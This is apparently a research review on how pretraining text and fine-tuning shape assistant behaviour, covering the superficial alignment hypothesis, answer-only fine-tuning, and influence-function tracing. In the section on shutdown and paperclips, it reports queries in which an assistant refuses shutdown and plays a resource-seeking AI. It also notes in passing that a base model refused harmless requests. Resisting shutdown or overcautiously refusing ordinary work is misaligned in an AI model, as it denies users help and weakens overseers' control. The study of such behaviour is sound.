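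Their most damaging result for LIMA suggests that a judge can mistake good style for a good answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using Zhou and colleagues' judging instructions, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time. On multi-step factual questions, however, GPT-4o preferred the specialised version, which was also more accurate. LIMA's main comparison also used human judges and mostly open-ended prompts, for which style is a larger part of quality.

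The two sides disagree less about assistant-like behaviour than about mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues accept that a model picks up the style of its examples very quickly, and being courteous and stopping at the end of an answer are much closer to style than to arithmetic.

The strongest recent defence redefines the hypothesis so that it is possible to measure it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how much information a person must add to a base model to reach a given score. If $T$ is a task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the base model's weights, the complexity of the task is

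$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program has to include whatever its author adds, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The base model and standard software libraries don't count toward the length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found, which give upper limits.

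With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 72.2% of school mathematics problems. None of the three base models tested had solved more than 29.6% unaided. Instruction following took a much longer program. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, to reach its best score of 68.5% on IFEval, a test made of instructions that software can check. Three megabytes is roughly the size of LIMA's training set as plain text, at four characters per token. An untrained network of the same design scored at most 26.6% with any method tried, and it presumably scored that high because almost any text satisfies some of the instructions.

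Post-training shortened the program needed to reach a good score more than it changed the score itself. Once developers had post-trained the models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (around 200 words of plain text) made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that the developers had included practice material for both tests in post-training, which is a reason to discount this result.

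This framework can accommodate the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, since reaching a very high score may take a longer program than reaching a fairly high one. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how good its score, for adaptation to count as superficial, so it's hard to say what result would refute them. A small amount of information can also matter a lot, since a single bit is enough to tell a model whether to comply with dangerous requests or refuse them.

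### Answers without questions

If pretraining teaches a model how to respond to requests, fine-tuning shouldn't need to include the requests. Two groups tested this in 2024 by removing the questions from fine-tuning sets and training on the answers alone.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on LIMA's answers without the prompts. Each training example contained only a marker for the assistant's turn and an answer. They used a model to judge the results against those of the same base model trained on the full prompt-answer pairs, so a score of 50% would mean the two were equally good. Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons after training on answers alone, and 2.4% with no fine-tuning. For OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining, the figures were 43.7% and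 4.7%.

Hewitt and colleagues estimated that slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers repeat the question in their first sentence, so the question isn't really missing from those examples. This repetition is one possible explanation, but OLMo's result hardly changed when they removed it.

They also tested untouched base models directly. Given an instruction, how often does a model assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to a good answer to some other instruction? In symbols, they checked whether

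$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{instruction}) > P(\text{other answer} \mid \text{instruction}).$$

The Llama base model passed 80.4% of the time and its fine-tuned version 77.4%. The OLMo base model passed 74.5% of the time and its fine-tuned version 74.3%. Guessing would give 50%. These rates probably understate the models' ability to identify right answers, because length alone lowers a text's probability, so a short wrong answer can score higher than a long right one. Askell and colleagues' scoring formula had corrected for this.

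So a base model has already learned which answer belongs to which request, but it fails to give that answer because it assigns more probability to something else, such as another question. In the genre formula from the prompting experiments, the model has learned $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, g)$ for pages that answer questions, and fine-tuning on answers gives those pages more weight.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) reached the same conclusion with four newer base models and human raters. After training on LIMA's answers alone, Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable responses to 87% of 805 instructions, compared with 93% for the version trained with the questions and about 5% for the base model. When raters compared the two trained versions, they called 82% of the pairs a tie. The version trained with the questions mostly did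 better at choosing a format to suit the request.

An and colleagues then added 500 refusals to 1,000 of LIMA's answers, again without the questions. The refusals included reasons, for example that the request involved harm to animals, but the model never saw a dangerous request during fine-tuning. The table gives the average refusal rate on four sets of dangerous requests.

| Base model | Answers only, no refusals added | Answers only, 500 refusals added | Questions and answers, 500 refusals added |
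|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 72% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 24% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 35% | 69% |

A third of the training texts were refusals, so a model that ignored the request would refuse about a third of the time. Llama refused 85% of dangerous requests and 29% of harmless ones that used similar words, so its refusals clearly depended on the request. Mistral refused less often, at 41% and 4%, but distinguished the two kinds of request just as well. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, refused 35% and 18%, which is much weaker evidence that it could tell them apart.

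A sufficiently capable base model can therefore already recognise a dangerous request, and post-training adds the policy of refusing it. Human writing could easily teach the recognition, since people often write that something is dangerous or illegal when nobody has asked for it. The evidence that human writing also teaches the refusals is weaker, because some of them contain the phrase "as an AI language model" and base models from 2024 could have been trained on many ChatGPT refusals found online. However, the older OLMo-7B still refused 68% of requests on one of the test sets after training on answers alone, compared with 97% after training on questions and answers together.

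An and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer threads on Stack Exchange may have taught the models to match answers to requests. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it, and one of their side experiments shows why it would be hard to test by fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,000 passages from news articles in a friendly, conversational tone, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the results. The trained model could explain how bees make honey and how to cook an omelette. GPT-4 gave its answers an average of 3.24 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the base model and 3.70 for the version trained on LIMA's answers. The news passages didn't answer questions, so the model probably didn't learn to do so from them, and a similar gain from training on Stack Exchange wouldn't show that models learned the skill there.

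### Poems, sums and chess

Hewitt and colleagues went further and fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, then tested them on general requests. The table shows how often each one beat the model trained on LIMA's full pairs.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
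| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Of the five kinds of text, only recipes are what most people would call everyday helpful writing, but they worked less well than poems for Llama. The model trained on poems didn't reply to everything in verse. The model trained on mathematics answered most requests in ordinary prose, but ended with the string of symbols that marks the final answer in its training data. Only the model trained on chess failed, replying to nearly everything with a chess game, perhaps in part because chess openings are so predictable.

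This result limits what LIMA can show about genre. Stack Exchange answers work well for turning a base model into an assistant, but sonnets also work to a lesser degree. If fine-tuning on a few hundred poems can bring out the habit of answering, the model already had that habit, and the choice of fine-tuning text is little evidence of which pretraining text taught it.

In the same paper, Hewitt and colleagues adjusted Llama-2-7B's probability for each next token without any training, using three rules they wrote by hand. One rule makes the text steadily more likely to end, another discourages tokens that the reply has already used, and the third makes 15 particular tokens more or less likely by fixed amounts. With all three, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons against the fine-tuned version, about the same as after training on mathematics or poems.

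Removing the rule about ending the response reduced the rate to 10.4%, a bigger drop than removing either of the other rules. Stopping is therefore a large part of what a judge recognises as following an instruction. The list of 15 tokens lowers the probability of "I", "We" and "Should" because the base model had been using them to refuse requests it had no reason to refuse. The source of this tendency to refuse is unclear, because Hewitt and colleagues had no guarantee that Meta kept instruction data out of Llama 2's pretraining.

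### Personality scores after more forum text

All the fine-tuning described so far trained models on replies. Continued pretraining uses plain documents and the original next-word objective, so it comes closer to testing how more training on a genre changes a model. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) used this method to make eleven versions of Llama-3-8B, training each on about 68.6 million tokens from a different part or mixture of the Pile, an open collection of text sorted by source. They gave every version a multiple-choice questionnaire of about a thousand items, which scores five personality traits from 1 to 5. Agreeableness, the trait closest to courtesy, covers being kind, cooperative and considerate.

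| Version | Further training text | Agreeableness | Standard deviation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | None | 3.07 | 1.39 |
| Technical Communicator | Stack Exchange, GitHub | 2.88 | 1.22 |
| Business Advisor | Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 3.08 | 1.28 |
| Inventive Technologist | Hacker News, GitHub | 3.11 | 1.14 |
| Legal Analyst | US court documents | 2.86 | 1.11 |
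| Scientific Mathematician | Scientific preprints, mathematics | 3.14 | 1.43 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the low score of the Stack Exchange and GitHub version to how people talk on technical forums. The text is full of "I" and "you", but they see the exchanges as transactional and often corrective, as when one user points out another's syntax error. As evidence, they cite measurements of the training text that found heavy use of personal pronouns and large swings between positive and negative wording.

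In the paper's own data, the Business Advisor is a counterexample to this plausible idea. Its training text also includes Stack Exchange, uses slightly more personal pronouns, and has the third-largest variation in wording of the eleven. Yet the Business Advisor's agreeableness was 3.08, practically the same as the original model's.

There is a more basic problem, which the following check brings out. (The check is this author's own and isn't in the paper by Wang and colleagues.) Suppose a model understood none of the questions and picked each answer from 1 to 5 at random. Its average would be 3, and its standard deviation would be

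$$\sqrt{\frac{(-2)^2 + (-1)^2 + 0^2 + 1^2 + 2^2}{5}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The original model averaged 3.07 on agreeableness with a standard deviation of 1.39, which is almost what random answers would produce. If the thousand questions divide evenly among the five traits, each score averages about 200 answers. Treating the answers as independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of

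$$\sqrt{\frac{1.39^2 + 1.22^2}{200}} \approx 0.13.$$

The difference is 0.19. A difference at least that large would appear about one time in seven even if the extra training had changed nothing, and with eleven versions and five traits there were 55 differences to compare. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, which would have shown how much the scores vary from one run to the next.

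Extraversion is the one trait whose change looks too big to be noise of this kind. It fell from 3.33 in the original model to 2.91 in the version trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub. But it fell in all eleven versions, including those trained on classic novels and medical papers, so there's no reason to attribute the drop to forums. Training on Stack Exchange may well make a model brusquer, but this questionnaire is a poor test of that. It would be better to give each version the same beginner's question and have people rate the replies for courtesy.

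### Removing a genre from pretraining

To find out what a model learns from a genre, a researcher would have to vary that genre's share of the pretraining data. Wettig and colleagues varied the mix of formats, but tested their models only on knowledge and common sense.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a general procedure for testing whether particular pretraining documents cause a behaviour. A researcher picks test questions on which a model shows the behaviour at a saved point in its pretraining, then searches the text used to train the model just before that point for documents that might have caused it. The researcher edits or replaces those documents, retrains the model from the previous saved point, and compares the result with the original model. Nadkarni and colleagues applied the procedure only to factual knowledge, such as whether a model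 can name the capital of France.

The scale of such an experiment needn't be an obstacle. Kandpal and colleagues removed 30% of a pretraining collection and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. Forums and comment sections make up less than a tenth of Wettig and colleagues' web sample.

Assistant-like behaviour would be harder to study than capital cities, though. Questions followed by answers appear throughout pretraining, so changing the data only in one late stretch would leave earlier learning in place. The experiment would probably have to change the data from the start of pretraining. Removing every forum would also remove a lot of writing about programming, and Nadkarni and colleagues warn that large deletions change word frequencies and subject matter as well as the intended target. Replacing each thread with a tutorial or manual page on the same topic would reduce that problem,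 and WebOrganizer's separate labels for topic and format would help researchers find replacements.

The answer-ranking test would suit such an experiment well because it requires no examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, either of which could teach the model the missing habit. If a model that had never read a forum still matched answers to requests about 80% of the time, forums would not be necessary for that skill. If the rate fell toward 50%, An and colleagues' guess about Stack Exchange would be much more plausible.

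Choosing individual documents is riskier than choosing a whole genre. In tests of factual knowledge, Nadkarni and colleagues found that existing methods for identifying the relevant training documents did not fully account for a model's correct answers.

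## Tracing model answers back to training documents

Training data attribution estimates which training texts made a model's answer more or less likely. If it worked well enough, researchers could find out which genres taught a model to be helpful without removing any of them and retraining. Much of the work so far uses influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s. Until 2023, researchers had applied them only to models with up to 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to base models with up to 52 billion.

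### Gradients and curvature

Researchers use influence functions to estimate which training documents made a particular answer likely. The prompt and the answer together form the query. A document's influence is how much the log-probability of the answer given the prompt would change if the training data contained one more copy of the document. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document, so influence functions estimate it from the finished model.

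The researcher calculates the query's gradient, which measures, for each weight in the model, how quickly the answer's log-probability rises as that weight increases. The researcher also calculates the document's gradient, using the document's own log-probability. Training on the document moves the weights roughly in the direction of its gradient, so if the two gradients point the same way, the document should make the answer more likely.

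The remaining ingredient is curvature, which measures how sharply the model's predictions on its training data get worse as a weight moves away from its current value. Where curvature is high, the rest of the training data holds the weight in place, and one extra document can't move it far. The calculation therefore divides by the curvature. With many weights that affect one another, this means multiplying by the inverse of a matrix:

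$$\text{influence}(z) \approx \nabla \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})^{\top} \, (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \, \nabla \log P(z).$$

Here $z$ is the document, $G$ is the curvature matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero.

An example with a two-weight model shows why curvature matters. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0.5) and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second.

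| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Dot product with the query's gradient | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| Influence, ignoring $\lambda$ | (1 × 2) / 4 = 0.5 | (0.5 × 2) / 1 = 1 |

Document A matters twice as much as document B by the dot product alone, but half as much after correcting for curvature, because A would change a weight that the other training data strongly constrains. Grosse and colleagues set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature. Here that would be 0.25, and the influences would become about 0.47 and 0.80. The correction also matters in real models. When they ranked passages by dot products alone, the top passages had no noticeable relationship to the query.

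$G$ is difficult to use in practice because it has one row and one column for every weight, which comes to about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries for 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC replaces this matrix with two matrices of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. It uses these to find a million directions that it can treat as independent, like the two weights in the example, and measures the curvature along each one. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by these million curvatures.

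Calculating a gradient for every document in the training data would still take as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues instead scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, about 5 billion tokens, and used each passage's gradient for many queries. They also left out the attention layers and considered only the part of the network that holds most of the weights.

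### Shutdown, paperclips and superintelligence

Many of the queries were answers from an early research version of Anthropic's assistant, but Grosse and colleagues calculated the influence of training documents using four base models, the smallest with 810 million parameters. The results therefore concern which documents made a base model able to give an answer, not why post-training favoured that answer over others. This makes them useful for studying what human writing taught the models, especially since these base models date from 2022, before ChatGPT.

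In the shutdown query, a user says an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a human crew to stay. Another top passage, about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert, involved no computer. The top passages were largely science fiction about AI systems that behave like people, often with some wish to survive.

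In two other queries, the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one, it planned paperclip production as if it were a superintelligent agent, including how to defend the factory against shutdown. In the other, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. Almost all of the highest-ranked passages for both were articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article explains that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch.

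Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating, at an abstract level, behaviour described in its training documents. They consider their results only weak evidence against the alternative, that it was planning towards its own goals, because a general planning ability could draw on so many documents that none would rank highly for influence. The results are good evidence that writing about AI contributed to what the Assistant says about itself. But they come from strange answers to leading questions, so they are poor evidence about how the model learned ordinary tasks such as explaining a recipe.

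The results also changed greatly with model size. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages for the shutdown query shared words such as "existing" with the answer but were unrelated to its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the paperclips query, one top text was mostly the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. When the researchers translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish, the English passages had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Counting the genres of a small model's top passages would therefore mostly measure shared vocabulary.

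### Many small contributions

An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the answer by $e$, or about 2.7. In Grosse and colleagues' plots of influences for eight queries on the largest model, values above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. A hypothetical 100-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a total log-probability of −100. If contributions simply added up, it would take 1,000 passages with an influence of 0.1 each to account for the whole answer.

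But the influence is spread unevenly. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, therefore describes a typical response as something between a splice of a handful of texts and a blend of millions.

Grosse and colleagues also checked for copying by comparing many of the assistant's answers with the training passages that shared the most words with them, where copying should be easiest to spot. Apart from famous quotations, they found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. To test whether the method could detect copying, they used six famous passages as queries, including the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and the top results always contained the passage. They could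 have missed subtler kinds of memorisation. Still, a typical polite answer probably has no single source page, so it makes more sense to ask how much each genre contributed.

### The ordinary questions

The paper prints 29 queries in full. Eleven consist of a user's message and an assistant's reply. Only three of those are ordinary requests for help: two school arithmetic problems and a question about where a bullet fired into the sky would go without gravity or air resistance. None of the 29 shows the assistant greeting the user, admitting that it doesn't know something, or refusing a request for dangerous information.

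Paid workers described the six most influential passages for each of seven queries. The table summarizes their descriptions of the passages that most influenced the largest model's answers to two of the ordinary questions.

| Rank | Bullet question | Problem about babysitting wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Article on the forces acting on rockets and falling rocks | A mathematics problem with its solution, followed by news from Spain |
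| 2 | Explanation of how physics uses quadratic equations | French translations of phrases about plumbing |
| 3 | Article on Galileo, Newton and Einstein | Guide to a points system for exams, with a percentages problem and an advertisement |
| 4 | School experiment on Newton's laws | Explanation of price-to-earnings ratios |
| 5 | Passage on how photographers use light | Series of mathematics problems |
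| 6 | Discussion of a bullet's muzzle velocity | Series of basic arithmetic problems |

Most of these passages are teaching material. Four of the bullet passages explain physics or its history, and four of the babysitting passages contain mathematics problems. The photography passage may have ranked highly only because photographers also take "shots". The plumbing phrases include "How much do you charge?" For the other arithmetic problem, the top two passages were a solved trigonometry problem and an explanation for general readers of why people tend to have fewer friends than their friends do.

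None of the twelve passages is clearly a forum thread, although the discussion of muzzle velocity might be one. For a different kind of query, the unfinished sentence "The Ring was brought to Mount Doom by", the top six results included a Stack Exchange sidebar listing questions about Tolkien and a forum post defending the films. The most likely reason for the difference is that people discuss *The Lord of the Rings* on forums, whereas they learn Newton's laws at school.

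The main weakness of these results as evidence about genre is that a score for the whole answer combines a passage's influence on the answer's facts with its influence on the answer's manner. The bullet answer is about physics, so physics passages rank highly whatever their form. Twelve passages are too few to separate the two influences.

Grosse and colleagues also found that the order of information affects its influence, which may favour writing in which a question comes before its answer. They made up a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Sentences that put the office before the name had consistently high influence. Influence was much lower when the name came first, and deleting the office from the sentence made no further difference. Translation showed the same pattern.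 A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order reduced this to 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone.

If requests and help behave the same way, a forum thread or an FAQ would teach answering better than an article that gives the same information without a question. This is an inference that nobody quoted here has tested. Grosse and colleagues also caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished weights, so full training might overcome the effect of order.

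### Reasoning questions and Stack Exchange

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the documents that influenced models' answers to factual questions with those that influenced their answers to three kinds of simple mathematics problem. The study used models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text.

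For factual questions, the models relied on mostly different documents for each question. For math problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same kind with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned a method from the documents. Many of the most influential documents showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code. Working through a problem step by step is part of explaining, so this is some evidence that models learn to explain from texts that show the steps.

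aiwithmike's blog summary of the paper reports that Stack Exchange and code were heavily over-represented among the top documents for the mathematics problems, but gives no figures. The summary also treats Stack Exchange as a source of code, so the site may have been influential because of its question-and-answer form or because of the large amount of programming on it. The finding concerns mathematics and doesn't show which documents teach courtesy.

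The natural measure of over-representation is an enrichment ratio. For a genre $g$,

$$E_g = \frac{\text{share of } g \text{ among the most influential documents}}{\text{share of } g \text{ in the whole corpus}}.$$

FAQs make up 0.4% of the web sample that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Suppose a researcher finds 4 FAQs among the 200 most influential documents for some answer. That is 2%, so the ratio of 2% to 0.4% is 5. A random draw of 200 documents would contain 0.8 FAQs on average, and 4 or more about 1% of the time. FAQs would therefore probably be overrepresented among the influential documents, but the ratio would be very uncertain.

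A genre can also have a high ratio but make a small contribution. Comment sections make up 8.3% of the same sample, so with a ratio of only 1.2 they would supply about 10% of the top documents, five times as many as the FAQs. The top 200 would also be a tiny part of a scan of 10 million passages. In Grosse and colleagues' scan, the top 1% of passages held at most about half of the positive influence, so a genre could contribute a lot through passages that never reach the top of the list.

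Topic can badly distort the ratio. Question-and-answer forums make up 0.8% of the web sample, but their share of programming pages could be higher, say 8%. If the top documents for a programming question were all about programming and 10% of them came from such forums, the ratio would be 12.5 against the whole web but only 1.25 against programming pages. The second ratio measures the effect of the question-and-answer form.

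### Do the rankings find the right documents?

All of this assumes that influence functions find the documents that matter, but *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly don't. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. The model then gave harmful answers to 90.5% of dangerous test requests, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 examples caused the change. For each harmful answer, an accurate influence method should therefore rank one of those 20 first.

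The best of the three gradient-based methods picked a correct example 7.3% of the time, slightly less often than the 8% expected from picking at random. In one case, the answer gave instructions for insider trading, and a method chose a harmless example about recycling paper. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, was right 97.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues used approximations other than EK-FAC and applied them to fine-tuning with a small set of added weights, not to pretraining. They attribute the poor results partly to errors in approximating the inverse curvature and to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Both problems may be smaller in Grosse and colleagues' setting. The methods also did well on some tasks, such as arithmetic problems, where they picked a training example of the same type as the test problem at least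 94% of the time.

Also, the recycling example may not have been a complete mistake. It and the insider-trading answer are both numbered lists of advice, and most of the words in a harmful answer are ordinary words in an ordinary layout, so a method that scores the whole answer may be responding to its form. That would be a serious fault in a search for harmful data, but a less serious one in a search for genres.

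Li and colleagues' last objection, that a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing, is harder to dismiss. Similarly, a document could make one polite sentence more likely without making the model more polite overall, so a researcher would need to use many queries and test the model's behaviour separately.

Another doubt is what counts as "the right document." In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) built a method called TrackStar and ran it on an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training data. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that matches words, on several thousand facts, such as which country Carleton College is in.

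BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. To measure a passage's effect on the model, Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. TrackStar's passages changed it more. Many of them didn't state the fact but reinforced a general expectation, such as which names and places are common. As models grew and trained for longer, the passages that affected the model overlapped more with those that stated the fact.

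This means a text can influence a model's helpfulness without looking like help. A wedding speech could make "Thank you" more likely, while a page that reads exactly like an assistant's answer could have little effect. Sorting web pages by how much they resemble an assistant, as the DCLM-fasttext filter does, therefore can't replace measuring their influence.

Chang and colleagues also show that small tests can overstate how well a tracing method works. They scored an earlier method, TRAK, from 0 to 1 on how high it ranked a sentence that states the fact. TRAK scored 0.401 when it had only about 300 wrong sentences to reject, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million.

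### Influence at the end of training

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for the effect of retraining a large network without a document. They instead treat influence functions as estimates of how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on the document while its weights and other predictions stayed close to their current values.

Influence measured at the end of training can understate the role of the documents that taught a model a common habit. When a model gives probability $p$ to the next word of a document, that word's pull on the model is proportional to $1 - p$. (Strictly, this is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the raw score from which the model calculates $p$.) A word with a probability of 0.5 therefore has 50 times the pull of one with a probability of 0.99. Early in training, thousands of threads that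 end in "Thanks, that worked" might teach a model how people respond to help. By the end, the model predicts the phrase easily, so those threads have almost no influence left, and a rarer kind of text may rank above them.

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the general point that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has it. They suggest tracking influence throughout training, which would mean calculating it at several checkpoints.

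They also describe a 2025 test in which Coalson and colleagues trained a small model on a billion tokens and used EK-FAC to rank its training documents by their influence on toxic outputs. Retraining without the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Retraining without half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

The document scores had mixed up three things: toxic passages, unusual words in harmless text, and common words such as "the" and "of" that toxic outputs share with everything else. The researchers then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic outputs, and during training they penalised the individual words that still scored highly, along with the words next to them. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. The influence scores therefore contained useful information that ranking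 whole documents had hidden. A polite answer also consists mostly of common words, so a simple ranking for courtesy would probably go wrong in the same way.

### Style as the thing to trace

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues came closest to tracing the manner of a model's answers in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), which looks for the sources of literary style. They trained a small model on 2 million tokens of Project Gutenberg books and had it continue sentences by various authors.

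Their method, DABGO, reverses the usual calculation. It makes two copies of the model, trains one slightly towards the generated text and the other slightly away from it, and then checks which training passages the two copies predict most differently. If $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the weights of the two copies and $\ell$ is the average loss per token, the score of a training passage $x$ is

$$|\ell(x, \theta_-) - \ell(x, \theta_+)|.$$

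To test the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues trained the original model for one step on the top-ranked passages and measured the percentage change in the probability of the generated text. The table compares DABGO with the embedding method Gecko, which looks for passages with similar meaning, and with random passages.

| Passages used | DABGO | Gecko | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 128% | 43% |
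| 5 | 259% | 178% | 46% |
| 20 | 471% | 259% | 43% |

Gecko did better with a single passage, and DABGO did better with 20. The researchers attribute this to style coming from many passages rather than one, which fits what Grosse and colleagues found for assistant answers. But the measure counts increases and decreases alike, and even random passages changed the probability by more than 40%, so the test is noisy.

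In a second, more direct test, the researchers removed each method's top 20, 50 or 100 passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Removing DABGO's passages worsened the retrained models' predictions of the generated texts more than removing those chosen by the other methods. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four generated texts and a tiny model, and an author's style isn't the same as a genre. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment on forum threads, manuals and lessons to learn whether DABGO can trace an assistant's manner.

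### How to trace an ordinary helpful answer

None of these studies traces ordinary courteous answers back to training documents and counts those documents by genre. Researchers could do this with existing methods, and the failures described above suggest how to design such a study.

The queries should be pairs of answers with the same facts and about the same length, one courteous and one blunt, and people should write them so that chatbot phrases don't creep in. The quantity to explain is then the model's preference for the courteous answer to a question $q$:

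$$f = \log P(\text{courteous answer} \mid q) - \log P(\text{blunt answer} \mid q).$$

A document's influence on $f$ is its influence on the courteous answer minus its influence on the blunt one. Suppose a physics textbook has influences of 0.060 on the courteous answer and 0.058 on the blunt one, and a forum thread has 0.030 and 0.005. The textbook ranks first by influence on the courteous answer alone, but the thread ranks first by the difference, 0.025 to 0.002. This is because the textbook mostly taught the physics that both answers share. The same kind of subtraction helped Coalson and colleagues.

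Other pairs of answers could isolate the other habits. One answer could admit ignorance while the other bluffs, or decline a dangerous request while the other complies. To isolate the habit of stopping, one text could end after the answer while the other goes on to invent a new question.

The model should have at least several billion parameters, because the results for small models were so superficial. Its developers would need to have published several training checkpoints and the training data, which would ideally contain little chatbot text. OLMo-7B comes fairly close. WebOrganizer could label each scanned passage by topic and format, so that the enrichment ratios would compare formats within a topic, such as forum threads about cooking with other pages about cooking. Even a rare format like FAQs would account for about 40,000 passages in a scan of 10 million from the web, enough to estimate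 their average influence as well as their share of the top documents.

A check like Grosse and colleagues' test with famous quotations would also help. If one answer in a pair sounds like a judge and the other doesn't, court documents should be strongly overrepresented among the training documents traced to the first answer. If they aren't, the method isn't detecting genre.

Even a clear result would have several possible explanations, because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, a text's structure, source and vocabulary can all produce the same score. If Stack Exchange were strongly enriched for clear explanations, the cause might be the question-and-answer layout, users voting for good answers, or the words that programmers use. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is most useful for suggesting which properties of data to test by changing what a model trains on. Here researchers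 could run the pretraining experiment suggested earlier, replacing each forum thread with an article that keeps its facts and most of its vocabulary. If the layout was the cause, the model trained on the articles should be worse at explaining.

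## How base models represent helpful people

Attribution identifies the training documents that influenced an answer. Researchers can also study a base model's internal representations to see which kinds of people the model represents similarly to an assistant. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Many traits and concepts correspond to directions in the space of possible lists. Researchers usually find a trait's direction by averaging the activations over text that shows the trait and subtracting the average over text that doesn't. They can then steer the model by adding a multiple of that difference to its activations while it writes. If the direction represents the trait, the output should show more of it.

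In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied this method to characters. They asked where the Assistant lies among all the characters a model can play, and whether pretraining or post-training put it there.

### From 275 roles to one direction

The study used post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, including editor, tutor, jester, ghost and hive. Each role had five instructions telling the model to play it. The researchers paired each instruction with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether each answer was in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the answers that passed to get a "role vector".

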